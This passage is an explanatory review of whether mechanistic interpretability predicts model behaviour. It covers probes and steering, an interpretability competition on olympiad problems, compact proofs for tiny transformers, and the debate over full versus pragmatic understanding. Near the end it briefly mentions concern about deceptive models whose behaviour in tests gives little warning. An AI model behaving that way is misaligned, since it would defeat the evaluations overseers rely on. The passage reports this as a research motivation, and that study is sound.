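In both studies the tasks were fairly simple. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a competition on much harder ones. Entrants get a mathematics olympiad problem and a model that solved it, and have to decide whether the model would also solve altered versions. One problem, for example, gives the side lengths of a triangle. The organisers wrote a short program that calculates the answer for other lengths, so they can produce as many variants as they like.

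Entrants may use weights, activations, token probabilities or any other statistic, so a good result would not by itself be evidence for circuit explanations. The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-weight model from DeepSeek. A probe on the activations was right in 58.4 percent of cases (±7.5), and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned in 69.2 percent (±10.1). Guessing would give 50 percent. The ranges overlap, so it is unclear whether the confidence classifier works better than the probe.

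The organisers planned to publish the final ranking on December 1, 2026, but no official results seem to have appeared by December 5. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) describe one team's entry and question the 58 percent, which is the score of the best layer. The average over all layers was 50.1 percent. When they chose the layer on separate data, the probe was right 55.2 percent of the time.

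Their own method uses probes to predict, from a model's activations on the prompt, how long the model would need to reason about a problem. They trained the probes on 497 olympiad problems, with no information about altered versions. If the predicted reasoning is short, they expect the model to still solve the problem when it is altered.

On the small models, the method was right in 10 of 14 hidden cases, compared with 9 for giving each model a fixed answer. Flipping a coin would get at least 10 of 14 right about 9 percent of the time. On the main track, the method was right in 14 of 21 cases, compared with 12 for fixed answers. However, the team used fixed answers for 11 of those 21 cases because it could not load the largest model into the competition's software.

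Another 34 labelled cases are more informative. The probes were right in 28, a rule based on the length of the problem's text in 24, and fixed answers in 18. Internal information seems to have added something beyond the text alone. However, the team had used the same 34 cases to decide that easier problems would be more robust. On a different set of mathematics problems, this relation reversed and the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.35, which is worse than guessing.

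Using probes, the researchers had found a correlate of robustness but not its cause. When they pushed one model's activations along the direction that represented difficulty, the model reasoned for as long as before. They tested only one direction at one strength, so a stronger push might have had an effect.

Ishraq and colleagues also tried a behavioural alternative, in which they had models answer reworded problems and checked whether the answers agreed. This method did no better, with an AUC of 0.46, even though it took about 28,000 tokens per problem.

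The competition's labels may explain some of these failures. An answer counts as robust only if it survives every kind of alteration. One kind adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the model has to report that no solution exists. The team estimates, from only seven problems, that this alteration decides more labels than any other. If so, "robust" would mostly mean that a model checks a problem's premises, which is different from having a sound method for solving the original problem.

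In all 20 cases where two of the small models had a label for the same problem, the labels also agreed. So far, the labels describe the problems more than the models. An entrant could do well by recognising tricky problems and learn little about how any particular model solves them.

### A good predictor without a circuit

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case of useful internal information. The study examined a language model that operates websites by choosing from a list of possible actions. In about a third of 2,071 steps, the model chose an action that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box that the page didn't have.

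A probe predicted these mistakes with an AUC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85 percent of the mistakes and spoiled 7 percent of the valid actions. The researchers also searched for the components responsible for the mistakes and changed their strength, but the best combination corrected only 8.9 percent of them.

The researchers could not find a circuit. The computation was spread over many components, and the part of the prompt that mattered varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, for instance, the model could take the action from its own history instead of the list. The probe would have been more useful for catching or correcting these mistakes than what the researchers learned about components.

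However, the probe's direction depended on the prompt's format. Pushing along that direction had much less effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. Without an account of the mechanism, the researchers could not know beforehand which changes would matter.

### Proving that a model will succeed

A proof is the most demanding kind of prediction. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then used an account of the mechanism to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

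A test that covers every possible input is also a proof. The small transformers have $64^4$ (about 17 million) possible inputs, few enough for a computer to test them all. Most tasks have too many inputs for this, so Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs.

Each model has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 61 and 60 and the others are far smaller, 61 gets about 77 percent of the attention and 60 gets nearly all the rest. The model then gives 61 the highest score.

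The first shortcut relies on attention averaging the contributions of the four numbers. The proof can cover the input (12, 40, 61, 7) by checking only simpler inputs that contain 61, 7 and either 12 or 40, but not both. If the model gets all of these right, it must also get (12, 40, 61, 7) right.

Shorter proofs rely on more of the account. For everything the account leaves out, they assume the worst. If $f$ and $g$ are the contributions of two parts of the network to the right answer's lead, then

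$$\min_x \left[f(x) + g(x)\right] \ge \min_x f(x) + \min_x g(x)$$

The right-hand side is quicker to calculate because the parts can be handled separately, but it can be much too low. For example, if each of two parts contributes −2 at worst, and the other part contributes 0 on that input, the true minimum may be −2 while the bound is −4.

The table shows the average results:

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
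|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the fuller account | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less calculation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes even less calculation, but its guarantee is far below the models' actual performance. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees were better for models that fitted the account more closely.

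The gap between 70.2 and 99.9 percent arises because Gross and colleagues couldn't prove, without a lot of computation, that all the small leftover errors would never combine in the worst possible way. They call this the main obstacle, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up. The account can still predict behaviour well despite the gap. For example, it implies that the order of the numbers hardly matters, and when the researchers deleted one of the parts that track order, average accuracy changed by only 0.01 percentage points.

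*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites follow-ups to this work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). It recommends the method for grading any causal explanation, since a good explanation should give a tight guarantee with a short proof. Circuit accounts of large language models leave much more unexplained than the account of these small transformers does, and assuming the worst about everything unexplained would probably leave no useful guarantee.

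None of these experiments shows whether a full circuit account predicts behaviour better than a single causal variable or a good probe. Researchers would have to compare all three on the same model and the same new questions to find out. Huang and colleagues come closest to doing this. Their best method led by the most on tasks whose algorithm was well understood, and by little or nothing on the exam questions. But the tasks also differ in other ways, such as how much they depend on memorised facts, so this is only weak evidence that fuller accounts predict better.

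### Whether to aim for full understanding

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against seeking complete mechanisms. They say that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp is about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They conclude that a short explanation must leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks are.

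This is convincing for a whole model but less so for one capability. A pocket calculator can replace a language model for addition. A model might need terabytes because it does thousands of things, some of which have short explanations. The point about rare cases is stronger. In the proofs by Gross and colleagues, leaving out small details that rarely affected an answer ruined the guarantee.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's past results. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that a network uses, but they barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team spent months studying one task in the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla. The components it found explained only part of the behaviour, and explained it less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

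Researchers had high hopes for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few active features, but the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving this work lower priority. Particle News reported that at the NeurIPS conference later that year, the company's interpretability team said it was turning to practical methods, while the head of OpenAI's team wanted to push further towards fully reverse-engineering networks. Barez and colleagues treat these two aims as separate research programmes, calling the first pragmatic, because it works on measurable stand-ins for safety goals, and the second ambitious.

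The sceptics accept that internal information is useful, but they dispute the value of a full account of the mechanism. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing circuits. The work on the website agent supports them, since changing activity along a single direction corrected far more mistakes than changing selected components. Neither side has the comparison needed to show whether a full account is worth having.

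The best argument for the ambitious programme is that a complete account of a model's mechanism could predict failures that nobody has seen. The probes that Huang and colleagues used as a baseline learned from examples of wrong answers, so they could not be trained on a kind of failure that has not happened yet. Barez and colleagues worry in particular about deceptive models, whose behaviour in tests would give little warning. A complete account would also cover new situations, as the clock algorithm covers every pair of numbers.

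Some evidence suggests that even a partial account of a mechanism can predict behaviour better than tests do. Counterfactual simulation, which doesn't need wrong answers to learn from, predicted errors better than most probes that do. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study of counting in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues used a model's attention patterns to work out a specific way to make it fail.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in April 2025 that researchers would have something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the comparison supports their own position, because an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active but cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

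Researchers can also use a mechanism to choose better tests, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes. They need much less than a full account of the mechanism to do this. Someone who knew only that a network adds by the pizza algorithm would first test the pairs of numbers for which that algorithm gives weak scores. Someone testing random sums would take much longer to find out whether the network gets those pairs wrong.
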